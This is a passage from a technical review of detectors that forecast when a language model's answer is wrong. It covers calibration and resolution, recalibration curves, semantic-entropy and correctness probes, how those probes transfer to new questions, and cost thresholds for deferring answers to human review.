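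Forecasts of log loss and margin can also be calibrated. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) defines a forecast of an average as calibrated if it equals the average outcome among the cases that receive it. For example, if four answers each receive a forecast log loss of 0.5 and their actual losses are 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 1.80, the forecast is calibrated because the losses average 0.5, even though none of them is close to 0.5.

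The definition of calibration depends on the loss used to train the detector. In *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, Gneiting and Resin (2021) define calibration separately for means, quantiles and other summaries. A detector trained with absolute error forecasts a median, so a forecast of 0.5 is calibrated if half of the answers that receive it have losses below 0.5. The median loss for those four answers is 0.075.

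For a forecast f of the mean of a target t, the squared error splits in the same way as the Brier score:

E[(f − t)²] = E[(f − E[t | f])²] − Var(E[t | f]) + Var(t)

Pohle illustrates the split with an outcome that is the sum of a signal and noise, each drawn at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome has variance 2 and, like a margin, can be positive or negative.

| Forecast | Miscalibration | Resolution | Mean squared error |
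|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The signal | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The signal with its sign reversed | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| The signal plus an error of variance 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1.5 |

Reversing the sign of the signal produces the worst forecasts in the table, but they have full resolution, and reversing them again makes them as good as the signal. The last forecaster is too extreme, like a detector fitted to too few questions. Multiplying its forecasts by two thirds removes the miscalibration and cuts the error to 1.33, but no rescaling recovers the resolution lost to the added error.

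This split also helps interpret the linear probes that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained to predict KL divergence. R² is the difference between resolution and miscalibration, divided by the variance of the target. An R² of −1.349 for the Qwen models therefore means that miscalibration exceeded resolution by 1.349 times that variance. Recalibration might remove most of the miscalibration, but R² alone doesn't show how much resolution would be left.

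### What recalibration can repair

Operators who need a chance of error can get one by recalibrating the detector's predicted log loss or margin. For example, a curve fitted to graded answers might turn a predicted log loss of 0.8 into a 25% chance of error.

The recalibration curve can't repair the ranking, however. If it is strictly increasing, it keeps every pair of answers in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. A detector that ranks errors badly because of its training target will still rank them badly after recalibration, although its probabilities will be better calibrated. This is the strongest reason to judge targets by resolution and ranking first.

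Suppose a test set contains only questions like Q1 and Q2. A perfect log-loss detector forecasts 0.916 for the first kind, which the model gets right, and 0.799 for the second, which it gets wrong, so the detector's AUROC for errors is 0. Converting its forecasts to risks with an increasing curve would leave the AUROC at 0. A curve that was allowed to fall could assign a risk of 100% to 0.799 and 0% to 0.916, because the two scores still distinguish the questions. Cherif similarly reversed the scores from semantic entropy, which raised AUROC on commonsense questions from 0.30 to 0.70, although only five of those 200 answers were wrong. Designers rarely allow a curve to both rise and fall, since it would also fit noise in the data.

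A curve cannot separate answers that have different risks but the same score. For example, a detector might forecast a log loss of 0.55 for each of two questions with two options. The formula derived earlier gives a 20% chance of error if the model assigns its answer a probability of 0.9, and 10% if it assigns 0.6. When the two kinds of question are equally common, a curve that uses only the log-loss forecast will give both a risk of 15%.

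A short calculation shows how much a score can lose in this way. Let p be the true chance of error given the activations and s any score computed from them. Then

Var(p) = Var(E[p | s]) + E[Var(p | s)]

The left side is the highest resolution that any detector reading those activations can have. The first term on the right is the resolution of s, and the second is the resolution s loses by giving the same score to answers with different risks. An ideal correctness detector loses none because it outputs p itself, but an ideal log-loss or margin detector may lose some. For example, the two groups described earlier with a mean margin of 1 had error rates of 16% and 40%. If they are equally common, a detector that predicts the mean margin loses 0.12² = 0.0144 of resolution, about a third of the total in the invented table.

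Bröcker proves that, for strictly proper scores in general, a forecast computed from another forecast cannot have more resolution than the original. Recalibration can therefore only preserve or reduce resolution.

This favours correctness as the target, but only for ideal detectors. In the ConfidNet and soft-label experiments, learning from limited right-or-wrong labels may have reduced resolution more than a mismatched target did.

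An operator can also give the recalibration curve a second input, the probability the model assigned to its answer. In the example with a forecast log loss of 0.55, this separates the 20% risk from the 10% risk. Because the second input adds information, it can improve the ranking.

### Fitting the curve

The simplest method fits a logistic curve with two parameters:

P(error) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w(s − m)))

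Here s is the detector's score, m is the score at which half of the answers are wrong, and w sets how steeply the risk rises. Silva Filho and colleagues note that this shape follows if the scores of right answers and those of wrong answers form bell curves of equal width. They trace the method to a classifier whose raw outputs were signed distances from a boundary, which are much like margins. Log-loss forecasts suit the method less well, since they can't go below zero and often have a long upper tail. Taking their logarithm first may help.

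Isotonic regression assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. If three equal-sized groups, ordered by increasing score, have error rates of 5%, 12% and 8%, it merges the last two and assigns both a risk of 10%. The merged answers now tie, which can change AUROC slightly and lose a little resolution. Isotonic regression is more flexible than the logistic curve but needs more data.

The number of errors in the graded set matters more than the number of answers. A set of 500 answers with a 2% error rate contains about ten errors, which is compatible with a true overall rate anywhere from 1% to 3.6%. Estimates of how the rate varies with the score are even less certain. Grading extra high-scoring answers finds more errors, but the operator then has to weight the results to correct for the uneven selection.

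The graded answers must also be separate from those used to train the detector, because its scores on its own training questions will look too good. Silva Filho and colleagues describe a way to use all the answers when data are scarce. The designer splits the questions into three parts, trains the detector on two, and fits the curve on the third. Rotating the parts gives three detectors, each with its own curve, and the final forecast is the average of their outputs.

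Correctness detectors need the same check, even though they already output probabilities. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which logistic regression is miscalibrated despite its strictly proper training loss. The example has two equally common classes and one input, which is spread evenly from −3 to 1 for one class and from −1 to 3 for the other. Where the ranges overlap, the true chance of either class is therefore 50%, but the best-fitting logistic regression outputs probabilities that climb from about 19% to 81%. A linear probe can be miscalibrated in the same way, and more training data won't help, because the error comes from the shape of the logistic curve.

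Błasiok and colleagues also show that, for any strictly proper loss, a forecast is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to it would lower its expected loss. So if a recalibration curve fitted on one set of graded answers clearly lowers the Brier score on another, the detector needed recalibrating. If it doesn't, the detector was already close to calibrated or the curve was a poor fit.

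Even a good curve corrects only the average error rate at each score, so forecasts can still be too low on one subject and too high on another. This is the multicalibration problem described earlier.

### Faults of binned calibration error

Most papers on detectors report expected calibration error, the average gap between forecast and outcome across bins, weighted by bin size. This measure is easy to understand but has several faults.

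The useless constant forecast described earlier gets a perfect score, so Silva Filho and colleagues recommend reporting a proper scoring rule alongside calibration error.

Forecasts that are too high and too low can cancel within a bin. If half of the answers in a bin have a forecast of 22% and an error rate of 38%, and the other half have a forecast of 38% and an error rate of 22%, the average forecast and the average error rate are both 30%, so the gap between them is zero.

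The measured calibration error can also depend on where the bin edges fall. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong, and the detector forecasts a 50.1% chance of error for every wrong answer and 49.9% for every right one. If the bins divide at 50%, the calibration error is 0.499. If both forecasts fall in the same bin, it is zero. Błasiok and colleagues instead use smooth calibration error, which measures how strongly the gaps between forecast and outcome are related to the forecast, counting only relationships that change gradually with the forecast. Tiny changes in the forecasts therefore have little effect on the result.

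Finally, chance makes well-calibrated detectors look miscalibrated. The observed error rate in a bin of 50 answers will differ from the true rate by several percentage points, and the calculation counts this difference as miscalibration. Using more bins leaves fewer answers in each, which increases the apparent error. Gneiting and Resin avoid choosing bins by using isotonic regression to estimate the average outcome at each forecast. Their method also works for real-valued targets, so an evaluator can apply it to log-loss and margin forecasts before converting them to error rates.

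### An audit of three confidence signals

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) provide one of the few Murphy decompositions that include an internal probe. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on six sets of factual and mathematical questions, giving 30 pairs of model and question set. They compared the model's stated confidence, a linear probe on its activations at the end of the prompt, and agreement among ten sampled answers. All three signals were available for 842 test questions from ten of the pairs, and the models answered 28% of these questions correctly.

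| Signal | Calibration error, 15 bins | Calibration error, 10 bins | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.0366 | 0.0326 | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.1713 |
| Internal probe | 0.0500 | 0.0338 | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.1524 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.0704 | 0.0680 | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.1465 |

Verbal confidence had the lowest calibration error, but it also had the worst Brier score and half the resolution of sampling agreement. Ghosh and colleagues explain that its calibration error was low because it stayed close to the average success rate. In nine of the ten cells, it never rose above 50% after calibration. Sampling agreement was the most informative signal but took about ten times as much computation. The probe came close to it, and the 0.006 difference in Brier score between them is small enough that another 842 questions could reverse it.

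The table also shows two problems with binning. Changing from 15 bins to 10 cut the probe's measured calibration error by a third. The three parts of the Brier score also don't quite add up to the full score. For the probe, they give 0.1529 instead of 0.1524, because binning replaces each forecast with the average for its bin, as Siegert explains.

Chance could account for the whole reliability penalty of both verbal confidence and the probe. Even when a signal is perfectly calibrated, each occupied bin adds about v/N to the measured penalty, where N is the number of answers and v is the average variance of the outcomes within bins. With v at about 0.15, ten bins add 10 × 0.15 / 842 = 0.0018. Both signals have penalties close to this, so the difference between them is weak evidence that either is better calibrated. Sampling agreement had a penalty of 0.0081 and was probably miscalibrated,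 though not by enough to cancel its advantage in resolution.

Ghosh and colleagues trained the probe to predict whether the semantic entropy of the ten sampled answers to each question was above the median for that cell, not whether an answer was correct. This makes the audit a real example of a detector trained on one target and recalibrated to predict another. The substitution worked fairly well, but nobody knows how a correctness probe would have done on the same questions. Answer disagreement can't detect an error that the model repeats in every sample, because those answers count as consistent.

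Some of the resolution in the table probably comes from differences between cells. Ghosh and colleagues calibrated the signals within each cell, so a signal with no information about individual questions would return the success rate of its cell, which produces some resolution when hard and easy cells are pooled. The correlation between verbal confidence and the probe rose from 0.086 before this calibration to 0.83 after it, an increase they attribute mostly to differences in difficulty between cells. The probes' task may also have been easy in some cells. In nine of the eleven cells with factual questions, a classifier given only the words of the question predicted disagreement at least as well as the probe did at the earliest layer where the probe worked.

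### Good calibration with poor discrimination

Cherif's comparison of six detection methods shows a larger mismatch between calibration and ranking. Semantic entropy was the best calibrated method, with a calibration error of 0.083, but its AUROC was only 0.527, barely better than guessing. Self-evaluation ranked answers best, with an AUROC of 0.688, but had a calibration error of 0.390. Measuring consistency across samples gave an AUROC of 0.638 and a calibration error of 0.372. Most of its risk scores lay between 0.05 and 0.20, where the actual error rates were 39% to 69%.

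A curve fitted to enough graded answers could correct the scores from self-evaluation and sample consistency, but no increasing curve would raise semantic entropy above 0.527. A curve fitted to a mixture of commonsense and scientific questions could also be badly wrong for either subject, because the models got 2.5% of the commonsense answers wrong and 93% of the scientific ones.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) estimates how many right answers a system loses when its confidence scores only partly separate right answers from wrong ones. The paper simulates 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, in which the scores for right and wrong answers overlap about as much as they do in real models. After isotonic regression, the scores were almost perfectly calibrated, and AUROC was 0.71. To cut errors from 25% to 5%, the system had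 to discard 52% of its right answers.

The 5% is a share of all questions, including those left unanswered. Out of 100 questions, the system would give about 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so 12% of the answers users saw would be wrong. Under the same assumed score distributions, reducing errors to 5% of the answers given would mean discarding about 97% of the right answers. That figure depends heavily on the assumed distribution of the highest scores, where there are few answers, but it shows how many right answers a strict standard can discard even when forecasts are calibrated.

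Better ranking reduces the loss of right answers. Yona and colleagues put this loss at about 28% for an AUROC of 0.85 and below 5% only for an AUROC of 0.95 or higher. They report that published methods mostly reach 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions, and conjecture that models may lack the information to do much better. Some internal detectors have done better on easier tests. Bhatnagar and colleagues' detector reached 0.940 on TriviaQA by using the answer as well as the question. These results show that the loss depends heavily on the questions and on what the detector uses as input, but they don't refute the conjecture, which concerns obscure facts.

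### What follows for each target

A detector trained on correctness outputs a probability of correctness directly, and if it learns its target well, it has the highest possible resolution for errors. In practice, its forecasts may still need recalibrating, and if it sees too few wrong answers in training, it can have less resolution than a detector trained on a less direct target, such as log loss or margin.

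Log loss and margin make most sense when reference answers are plentiful but grades are scarce. A designer could train a probe with thousands of weights on 10,000 questions without grading any answers, then grade 500 answers to fit a curve with two or three parameters. The detector loses some resolution because answers with the same forecast can have different risks, but it may gain from the more informative labels. For margins, the designer should use the graded answers to find where the risk reaches 50%, since an average margin of zero doesn't imply that half of the answers are wrong.

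It is still unclear whether that trade-off is worthwhile. The experiments with ConfidNet and with soft labels mainly measured how well detectors ranked examples, so they don't show how well calibrated each version was or how many graded examples it would need to become well calibrated. The three-way comparison proposed earlier could help settle this if the experimenters also recalibrated each probe with 100, 500 and 2,000 graded answers and reported reliability and resolution separately.

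## Which targets hold up on unfamiliar questions

An operator who uses a detector on a new subject may have no graded answers in that subject to check or retrain it. Most of the experiments described so far trained and tested detectors on questions from the same source, so they don't show how well the ranking holds up on a new subject.

The target can affect performance on unfamiliar questions because it determines which features of the activations help the detector during training. Suppose a model gets 90% of geography questions and 30% of chemistry questions right, and the training set has equal numbers of each. A detector trained on correctness can reach an AUROC of 0.81 just by recognising the subject, but that detector would score 0.5 on a set of questions that are all about law. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and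 Yeo, 2025) lists other shortcuts of this kind. A model that guesses on questions with two options is right half the time, so a detector can improve its score by recognising the format. Answer keys can also be incomplete. If a key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, "mathematics" is marked wrong, and a detector may learn to predict errors on every question of that type.

Log loss and the margin also use the answer key, so they reward many of the same shortcuts. A target computed without the key might avoid some of them.

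### Semantic entropy as a target

Semantic entropy is the best-known target of this kind. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, computed it in three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A separate language model checks whether one answer implies another, and two answers belong together if each implies the other.
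3. Take the share p_k of answers in each group and compute H = −Σ p_k ln p_k.

If seven of ten sampled answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne, the semantic entropy is 0.80. It is 0 if all ten agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. No step requires the correct answer, so a designer can train on questions that nobody has answered. Drawing ten samples takes a lot of compute at run time, but a probe that predicts semantic entropy from activations needs them only in training.

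Kossen and colleagues divided the entropies into high and low at the threshold that made each group as uniform as possible, then fitted a logistic regression. The probe therefore estimates the chance that entropy is high, not the chance of error.

Probes trained to predict semantic entropy were compared with linear probes trained on correctness, using five language models and four question sets. Both kinds were scored by AUROC on how well they separated wrong answers from correct ones. On the kind of question used in training, neither was consistently better. The average difference ranged from 2.0 points in favour of correctness to 2.8 points in favour of semantic entropy. On unfamiliar question sets, the semantic entropy probes did better for every model. Their advantage ranged from 2.2 points (±0.4), in one of two tests on Llama-2-70B, to 10.5 points (±3.5) for Mistral-7B.

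This is the most direct evidence that a detector's target affects how well it transfers. However, it is unclear whether the detectors were trained on one question set and tested on the others, as the main text states, or trained on all but one and tested on the remaining one, as a figure caption states. A correctness probe trained on a single set has more opportunity to learn that set's peculiarities, so the advantage might be smaller with varied training data.

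Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that semantic entropy is a property of the model, so the model's activations may represent it more directly than they represent agreement with an external answer key. In support of this, the entropy probes predicted high or low entropy more accurately than the correctness probes predicted correctness. The second is that correctness probes learn which subjects the model is good at, as in the geography example.

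One experiment suggests that the entropy probes respond to the model's state. When Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions of entropy also fell, although it had never trained on questions with passages. But a probe can also use the type of question as a shortcut to predicting entropy. Yes-or-no questions tend to have low entropy because they allow few different answers, and Kossen and colleagues suspect that this inflated the probes' scores at predicting entropy on a set of biomedical questions. Entropy can also be high without any mistake when a question has several right answers, as when a model names physics, mathematics and medicine as Bernoulli's fields.

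Later comparisons are less favourable to semantic entropy, though they mostly test detectors on familiar kinds of question. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B. On HaluBench, a question-answering dataset, two probes trained on semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.67, while the best correctness probes reached 0.91. The comparison may be unfair to the two semantic entropy probes. The dataset has the same 250 right and 250 wrong responses for all twelve models in the wider study, which suggests that other systems wrote them. A model's uncertainty about a question is weak evidence of whether another system answered it correctly.

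*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared a correctness probe with semantic entropy computed from sampled answers. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored higher than the probe for Llama-3.2-3B (0.884 against 0.813) and Ministral-8B (0.823 against 0.750), tied with it for Gemma-3-4B, and scored lower for Qwen3-4B (0.844 against 0.888). Many of Qwen's answers had zero entropy, and some of those were wrong.

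### Errors the model repeats

A model that always gives the same wrong answer looks certain. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call such an answer a self-consistent error. They sampled 15 answers per question at a temperature of 0.5 and counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the greedy answer. On a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

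Tan and colleagues tested how hard each kind of error is to detect, using test sets with equal numbers of errors and the same right answers. The table shows the range of AUROC across four models and two question sets.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy from sampled answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Correctness probe, familiar question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
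| Correctness probe, unfamiliar question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy fails to detect self-consistent errors because, by definition, they have an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value, so no right answer can score lower. If 92% of right answers also have zero entropy, they tie with the errors. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.46. The AUROC can slightly exceed 0.5 if the entropy is computed from different samples than those used to define the errors.

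Tan and colleagues did not test probes trained on semantic entropy, but a probe that predicted it perfectly would fail in the same way. The other targets at least label these errors correctly. If a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to a wrong answer, the log loss is at least 4.6 and the margin is at most −4.6.

Correct labels help only if the model's activations distinguish errors from right answers. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that the activations often don't. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because it strongly associates Obama with Chicago. The same association lets it say correctly where he studied. To identify such errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's output changed. If it changed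 more than it did for the average right answer, they attributed the error to an association.

For Llama-3-8B, existing detection methods had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.69 on association errors and 0.86 to 0.93 on other errors. Association errors made up 16% of all errors but about 29% of those on the most popular subjects, which users are likely to ask about more often. Their activations largely overlapped with those of correct answers, which limits a detector whatever it is trained to predict.

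More informative inputs improve detection even when the target stays the same. Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated Qwen2.5-14B's error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read each answer and combined a probe on the second model's activations with the original probe. On self-consistent errors from an unfamiliar question set, this raised the AUROC from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88.

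### How far correctness detectors transfer

Correctness probes can transfer well between sets of factual questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on TriviaQA and tested them on other material without retraining. As a baseline, they trained a predictor on a separate model's embedding of the question, so it had no access to the tested model's activations. The table gives the range of AUROC across six models.

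| Test questions | Probe on activations | Predictor using question text |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The text predictor did slightly better than the probe on TriviaQA for most models but lost most of its advantage over guessing on other datasets, so the probe must have learned something beyond the question's topic. The probe failed on word problems but not on simple sums, so the difficulty seems to be multi-step reasoning rather than arithmetic. Training on GSM8K questions improved results on GSM8K, but training on more trivia questions did not.

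Probes can also fail to transfer between sets of factual questions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and found AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other sets. On HaluEval, which pairs questions with correct and made-up answers, the AUROCs were 0.18 to 0.47, so the probes tended to rank correct answers as riskier than made-up ones. Probes retrained on HaluEval reached 0.99, using a direction in activation space almost perpendicular to the one learned from TruthfulQA.

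Pooling several tasks in one training set can hide the problem. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined RAGTruth, a benchmark in which models answer questions, summarise articles and turn structured data into prose. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its responses to the data task, 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. Flagging every response to the data task and nothing else gave an AUROC of 0.712, compared with 0.714 for a probe trained on semantic entropy and 0.746 for the leading published method. A logistic regression on the activations reached 0.795 overall but only 0.64 to 0.69 within each task. It scored 0.51 when trained on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD.

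Transfer to a new language model is a separate problem, because a probe's weights fit one model's activations. After an upgrade, the operator has to train a new probe or keep the old model running as an observer. The second option works only if the detector still works on text the old model didn't write. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* reports that its correctness probes for long answers generalised to unfamiliar model outputs.

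### Program correctness and verdict correctness

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two language models write programs and then answer yes or no to whether each program was correct. They trained the same kind of linear probe on each of two labels: whether the program passed its tests, and whether the model's verdict was right. When a model correctly rejects a faulty program, the first label is "wrong" and the second is "right".

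Both probes read the activations from which the model produced its verdict. Campos and colleagues tested how well the probes transfer between LiveCodeBench (algorithmic puzzles) and BigCodeBench (practical tasks), and between Python, C++ and Java. The table gives each probe's AUROC on the label it was trained to predict.

| Training and test data | Qwen3-Coder: program | Qwen3-Coder: verdict | gpt-oss: program | gpt-oss: verdict |
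|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench only | 0.844 | 0.699 | 0.793 | 0.829 |
| LiveCodeBench, then BigCodeBench | 0.656 | 0.480 | 0.575 | 0.478 |
| BigCodeBench only | 0.688 | 0.639 | 0.649 | 0.507 |
| BigCodeBench, then LiveCodeBench | 0.697 | 0.516 | 0.690 | 0.476 |
| Same programming language | 0.878 | 0.761 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| New programming language | 0.790 | 0.668 | 0.693 | 0.668 |

The program probe kept some of its skill on a new benchmark, while the verdict probe fell roughly to the level of guessing. The verdict probe's score fell less with a new programming language. For gpt-oss, the new language lowered the program probe's score more than the verdict probe's (0.17 against 0.11), but the program probe still scored slightly higher.

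Part of the reason may be that the models tend to make different kinds of mistakes on the two benchmarks, so a probe trained mostly on one kind then has to detect another. The published pass and acceptance rates imply that about 56% of Qwen3-Coder's wrong verdicts on LiveCodeBench were acceptances of faulty programs, compared with 84% on BigCodeBench. For gpt-oss, the shares were about 10% and 46%.

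Campos and colleagues attribute much of the program probe's success to recognising problems that the model tends to fail. When they compared programs written for the same problem in an unfamiliar language, every method had an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.64.

This experiment shows which of two quantities is easier to predict after the data changes. It doesn't show which training label better predicts a fixed outcome, because the test label changes along with the training label. It also suggests that a probe trained on the margin or log loss of these yes-or-no verdicts would face the same changing mix of mistakes.

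### Whether detectors read the model's state

Some benchmarks let a detector succeed without learning anything about the model. Hussain and Kantarcioglu point out that in four of their six collections, including HaluEval, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a made-up one. Comparing the words in the two answers, with no access to the model, gave an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. Their probe scored 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the language model wrote its answers freely. The 0.99 that retrained probes reached on HaluEval in *The Confidence Manifold* may be partly due to the same artefact.

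The two collections without this flaw gave very different results. The word comparison still reached 0.77 on HaluBench, so part of the correctness probes' 0.91 may also come from wording. On RAGTruth, nearly every method scored between 0.39 and 0.57, though the results table lists one exception at 0.78, which contradicts the text. When trained on HaluBench, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe scored between 0.48 and 0.60 on the other five collections.

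Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested in another way whether probes read the model's own state. They trained probes to predict one model's correctness from its own activations or from those of another model reading the same question. On complete test sets, the other model's activations usually worked about as well. The two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so the probes, like P(IK), may mostly have learned how hard each question is. On questions that only one model got right, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics.

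Some probes learn more than wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined published probes that separate true statements from false ones. Probes trained on number comparisons classified 97% of statements about Spanish–English translations correctly, while a predictor that used only the words got 49%. But a probe that reads the model's internal state can still fail to transfer. One trained only on "larger than" statements classified 7% of "smaller than" statements correctly in one model and 55% in another.

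A detector should also beat the model's output confidence, the average probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) compared the two on 500 TriviaQA questions with seven models of up to 7 billion parameters. Confidence had a higher AUROC than the detector for the five largest models, by 0.02 to 0.10, but it is available only after the model has answered.

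The probes in that experiment were weak. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best one had an AUROC of 0.671, while confidence had 0.752. Before the model had answered, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe reached 0.758 on TriviaQA with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, and Bhatnagar and colleagues' reached 0.873. All three probes were trained to predict correctness, yet the differences between them are larger than most of the differences between targets. In Tan and colleagues' tests, correctness probes easily beat the answer's probability, which scored only 0.46 to 0.63 on self-consistent errors.

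Confidence has the advantage of requiring no training, so it can't pick up a training set's shortcuts. In the code experiment, its AUROC for program correctness barely varied with the programming language. On an unfamiliar language, it scored 0.755 for Qwen3-Coder, below the probe's 0.790, and 0.691 for gpt-oss, about the same as the probe's 0.693.

### Finding the cause of a failure

When a detector fails on new questions, a designer can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. A good first step is to retrain the probe on the new questions with the same label, layer and model. If the score recovers, as it did with GSM8K, the activations contain the signal and the probe learned the wrong direction from the original training data.

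If retraining doesn't help, the problem may be the probe's input. Campos and colleagues tested this by training probes on small slices of the activations from the same layer. For Qwen3-Coder's verdicts in an unfamiliar language, a six-dimensional slice chosen for its influence on the verdict gave an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75, while random slices of the same size gave 0.48 to 0.61. At some layers of gpt-oss, the chosen slice did no better than a random one. Tan and colleagues also changed the input, by adding a second model.

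To show that a detector fails on unfamiliar questions because of its training target, a test must change only the training label and have every detector predict the same outcome. Kossen and colleagues' comparison comes closest to this, and it favours semantic entropy over hard correctness labels. It did not include soft labels, which are also based on several samples of the model's answers but, unlike semantic entropy, count an error as an error even when the model repeats it.

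No published study appears to have tested how well probes trained on a language model's log loss or margin transfer to new questions. The closest evidence is Ahdritz and colleagues' work on next-token uncertainty. Their probes transferred well from Wikipedia to other material, but the labels they were trained on only loosely resemble log loss.

Log loss is a particularly risky target when the question format changes. A model that gives every option the same probability has a log loss of 1.39 with four options and 2.30 with ten, but its margin is 0 regardless of the number of options. A detector trained to predict log loss on four-option questions may therefore predict values that are too low on ten-option questions. Longer reference answers also raise log loss.

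The three-way comparison proposed earlier could fill much of this gap if it held out whole subjects and formats and added semantic entropy and soft labels as targets. Each detector would also need a version retrained on the held-out material, to show how much signal was available there. The experimenters should score self-consistent errors separately, since a small number of them could have little effect on an average over all errors.

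## How the target changes decisions to defer or to ask for human review

The operator has to weigh the detector's forecast against the drawbacks of passing a question to a stronger model or a person, or of declining to answer it.

### When deferring is worth its cost

Let e be the chance that the model's answer is wrong, d the damage that a wrong answer does, and k the cost of deferring. Accepting the answer costs e × d on average. If the fallback is always right, deferring costs k whatever the model would have answered. Deferring is therefore cheaper when

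e × d > k, or equivalently e > k/d

If a review costs $2 and a wrong answer costs $50, the operator should defer whenever the chance of error is above 4%.

Chow published this rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold the risk falls. With a threshold of 20%, risks of 4% and 12% lead to the same decision. An operator whose costs never change could therefore train a detector to separate answers with risks above the threshold from those with risks below it. If the costs did change, that detector would need retraining, whereas one that predicts a probability would still be usable.

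Meteorologists use the same rule in their cost-loss model, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces to the early twentieth century. A user can pay a fixed cost to protect against bad weather, or do nothing and risk a larger loss. Protection is worth the cost when the chance of bad weather exceeds the cost divided by the loss. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, which is worth taking whenever the forecast probability is above 10%.

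Real thresholds are often even lower. Richardson cites studies with cost-to-loss ratios of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.01 to 0.12 for choosing how much fuel an aircraft carries, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. If the cost of reviewing an answer is a similarly small fraction of the damage it could prevent, a detector has to distinguish a 2% risk from a 5% risk, which is hard to learn from grades.

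### Three groups of questions

A detector trained on correctness forecasts e directly. A forecast of log loss or margin has no natural threshold in this rule, and it can also rank answers wrongly. Suppose there are three invented groups of two-option questions, and every detector forecasts the true average of its target for each group.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability for its answer | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
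| Share of answers right | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Average log loss | 0.441 | 0.470 | 0.531 |
| Average margin | +0.678 | +3.676 | +0.365 |

Group C has the highest log loss and the lowest margin, so both detectors would defer its answers first, although they are wrong half as often as answers in the other groups. If each group has 1,000 questions and reviewers can check 1,000 answers, reviewing group C would catch 50 of the 250 errors. Reviewing answers picked at random would catch about 83, and reviewing either of the other groups would catch 100.

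The mistake also costs money when the operator can review an unlimited number of answers. Suppose a wrong answer costs $100 and a review costs $7, so the threshold is 7%.

| Answers reviewed | Average cost per question |
|---|---|
| None | $8.33 |
| All | $7.00 |
| Group C | $9.00 |
| Groups B and C (the two highest log losses) | $8.00 |
| Groups A and C (the two lowest margins) | $8.00 |
| Groups A and B (risk above 7%) | $6.33 |

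No cut-off on log loss or margin selects groups A and B without also selecting group C. With either detector, the best policy is to review everything, which needs no detector. Richardson defines a forecast's value as its saving over the best fixed policy, divided by the saving that perfect forecasts would make. By that measure, the correctness detector has a value of about 10% and the other two have none.

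The fault lies in using the forecasts alone. If the operator also knows the model's confidence, the formula derived earlier for two options recovers the true rates. For group C it gives

0.60 + (0.531 − 0.673) / (−0.405) = 0.95

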